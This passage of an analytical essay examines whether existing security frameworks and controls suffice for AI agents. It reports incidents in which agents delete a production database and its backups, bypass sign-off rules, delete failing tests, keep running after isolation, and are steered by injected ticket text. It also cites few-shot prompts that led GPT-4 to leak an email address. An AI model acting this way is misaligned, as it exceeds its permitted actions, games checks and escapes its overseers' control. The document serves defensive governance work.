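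A better argument in the same paper is about what frameworks examine, and it doesn't depend on the dates. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework mostly govern an organisation's processes, so an auditor can confirm that a company assesses its AI risks without learning how its system behaves. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate the difference with published test results for an early version of GPT-4, which had someone's email address in its input. The model never revealed the address when it wasn't prompted towards disclosure, but it did so 51% of the time when given one example of a model disclosing such an address, and 84% of the time when given three. The model is long out of date, but a company using it could have had the same sound privacy policy in all three cases.

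Another problem is that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access, as one reader objected under NIST's August post. A second reader commented that an organisation can know every identity and approve every authorisation yet still lose track of whether the agent is acting within the authority it originally received. Companies have this problem with employees too, but they can train, supervise and dismiss them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to agents.

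*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the gap may last. Defences built for systems that only take in and produce text don't transfer cleanly to systems that act. Several promising defences, including new safeguards for MCP, also require institutions to cooperate in ways that nobody has yet organised. The paper counts more than 10,000 public MCP servers, and the hotel-software firm can't make those servers safer by improving its own controls.

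### The case for waiting

The Five Eyes advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is sensible because nobody can yet check properly whether an agent is secure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current tests may be sensitive to small changes in wording and reflect real conditions only partly, which leaves reliable validation "nearly impossible". Following the advice limits what a company could lose, even if it can't measure the risk. Waiting is also easy to reverse, since the company can connect an agent to its customer database later but can't undo a leak. The agencies also suggest looking at other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value, so the company may not need an agent at all.

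The advice is hard to follow, though. The agencies don't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive", and almost any useful agent at the hotel-software firm would see guests' names. They also don't explain how anyone will know when standards have matured enough. And they seem to expect many organisations not to wait. They note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and recommend human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, neither of which is a low-risk task.

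Withholding access also only protects a company from the agents it deploys itself. Hugging Face did not deploy the agents that broke into its servers, and the gym's booking company did not deploy the agent that changed its waiting list.

A single guidance document from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners supports all three positions. The agencies tell organisations to use established frameworks, warn that mechanisms designed for people may not carry over, and advise keeping agents to low-risk work. An organisation can follow all of this advice by applying the old controls now, expecting some to fail, and keeping the stakes low where those controls fail. The guidance is less consistent about how long to limit agents to low-risk work, so a company could quote whichever passage suits it. The introduction sets no time limit, but the conclusion advises organisations to begin with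 low-risk tasks and, until standards mature, to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

### Which failures would existing controls have prevented?

Whether agents need new frameworks or better use of existing ones depends partly on why agents have failed so far. In some cases, a well-known control would have worked, but nobody used or enforced it. In others, the control exists but is too coarse for an agent. For the rest, no reliable control exists.

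| Failure | Closest existing control | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS's agent deletes the live database and its backups | Least privilege, separate backups | Unused |
| Kiro takes down an Amazon cloud service | Least privilege, two-person sign-off | Not enforced |
| A loop makes 2.3 million paid calls | A spending limit | Unused |
| Anthropic's test models reach the internet | Blocking outbound connections and testing the block | Not enforced |
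| The log shows the engineer's name for the agent's work | A separate account | Unused |
| The agent sends Porto's screenshot to Leeds | Information flow rules, narrower permissions | Too coarse |
| The agent deletes failing tests | Permission to change a folder, code review | Too coarse |
| Users approve dangerous commands | Human approval | Too coarse |
| An auditor's sample misses the bad replies | Periodic audit | Too coarse |
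| A misbehaving agent keeps working after someone disconnects its machine | Isolating the machine | Too coarse |
| A hostile ticket steers the model | Input validation | None reliable |
| The gym agent removes a stranger from the waiting list | Instructions, approval | None reliable |
| Nobody can establish why the agent acted | Audit logs | None reliable |

In some incidents, existing controls were unused or unenforced. PocketOS is the plainest case, although the company didn't knowingly ignore least privilege. It believed its token was already narrowly scoped, and a quick test would have exposed the mistake. Amazon had a two-person sign-off rule, but Kiro could bypass it with the engineer's elevated access. An engineer with the same access could presumably have done so too, so the weakness was in how Amazon enforced the rule.

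Anthropic's case is less obvious because models attacking real companies during a test was a new problem, but the open internet connection was an ordinary one. Anyone who runs hacking exercises has to block the test machines from the internet and check that the block works. That check would have protected the three companies whether or not the models correctly identified their surroundings.

I have classed the Porto leak as a case of coarse controls because the support desk might offer only "read all tickets", in which case the firm would have to write its own filter. The leak could arguably go with the unused controls, since a token limited to the Leeds hotel's tickets would have prevented it. If the product offered a permission for each hotel, the leak would be a simple case of neglect.

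Permissions are less effective at preventing an agent from deleting tests. A rule could block the agent from editing test files, but tests are sometimes wrong and need to be changed. A person who reads the change can usually tell whether it is legitimate, so review before deployment helps more than narrower permissions.

The placement of human approval is the most debatable. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, even early in a session, which could justify calling the control unreliable. But they were answering one prompt after another on a practice task. Someone who approves three actions a day, and sees the passport numbers in an attachment before it goes out, has a much better chance of catching a dangerous action. No published experiment appears to have tested approval properly under those conditions.

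Audits and incident response mostly need adjusting. Auditors can add automatic checks of every reply, at least for errors that a rule can describe, and responders can revoke an agent's credentials as well as isolating its machine.

Prompt injection has no reliable control, even though some architectural defences do very well in tests. Those defences limit what a misled agent can do, often leaving tasks unfinished, but they don't stop injected text from misleading the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend validating inputs and filtering for injections, and say such measures can "partially mitigate" common risks.

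Better booking software would have blocked the gym agent's action, so for the booking company the failure was an ordinary missing check. Andrew, the agent's user, had fewer options. He could have told the agent not to affect other members, but it might have ignored the instruction. He could also have approved every step, but that has all the weaknesses of approval. No permission setting could have expressed the rule that testing a flaw shouldn't take away a stranger's place.

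Neither the logs nor the model's own account can reliably show why an agent acted. This matters more for preventing the next incident than for containing the current one, because a firm that misunderstands the cause may fix the wrong thing.

Counting the rows in the table would prove little, because a missing control is easy to recognise after an accident and companies seldom publish the cases in which their controls worked. Most of the real damage in the table comes from unused or unenforced controls, while much of the evidence on prompt injection comes from experiments. This is stronger evidence than a count, and it favours NIST's view of what to fix first. But it dates from before many attackers had taken an interest in agents, and NIST concedes that an agent with strictly limited authorisation may still find a way to gain more.

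In most of the rows with coarse controls, the remedy is a finer version of an old control, which weakens the claim that agents need entirely new frameworks. Waiting to deploy agents makes most sense where no reliable control exists, which suggests a narrower rule than keeping agents to low-risk tasks. PocketOS needed a better token and a better backup rather than a ban on agents. The case for delay is much stronger for an agent that reads strangers' text and can also change live systems.

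### Do current frameworks mention agents?

Some existing frameworks already mention agents. NIST's zero trust design has had a passage on AI and other software agents since 2020, and SP 800-53 covers processes that act on behalf of users. The Five Eyes guidance, Singapore's framework and NIST's ten tenets deal specifically with agents, though all three are voluntary. AIUC-1 offers certification. Galdon Clavell and colleagues report that it combines independent audits with technical testing and is marketed as a "SOC 2 for AI agents".

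NIST has not yet published a version of SP 800-53 for agents or finished its AI version of the Cybersecurity Framework, and the AI Act has no separate category for agents. A company can therefore meet the requirements its customers and regulators most often ask about without anyone asking how its agent works.

### New standards on the way

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published on 9 December 2025, covers risks including hijacked goals, tool misuse, poisoned memory and failures that spread between agents. The hotel-software firm could learn something from an afternoon with the list, but an auditor couldn't check the firm against it, because it contains risks rather than requirements.

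A week later NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which adapts the Cybersecurity Framework's outcomes to AI. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. They write that the profile is not meant to replace existing frameworks. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's project page for the profile still listed its status as reviewing comments. NIST has to publish a full public draft before any final version.

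The SP 800-53 work is more detailed and further behind. A control overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system, and it could fill in blanks such as how often to review an agent's account. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and now proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. The only overlay text so far is an outline from January 2026 for predictive AI. In early December, almost sixteen months after the concept paper, the page for the project, which NIST renamed from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October, still listed no overlay text for agents.

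The AI Agent Standards Initiative is a programme of work, not a standard. NIST launched it on 17 February 2026, and *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) adds that the agency will look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines to inform industry's work. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March, and its identity project has since produced the ten tenets.

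NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) confirmed on 2 November that the agency will update its incident guide, SP 800-61. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans a task group on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them, with a new index for attacks on agents. Testers and auditors could use it to describe the same attack in the same words. Comments are open until 18 December 2026.
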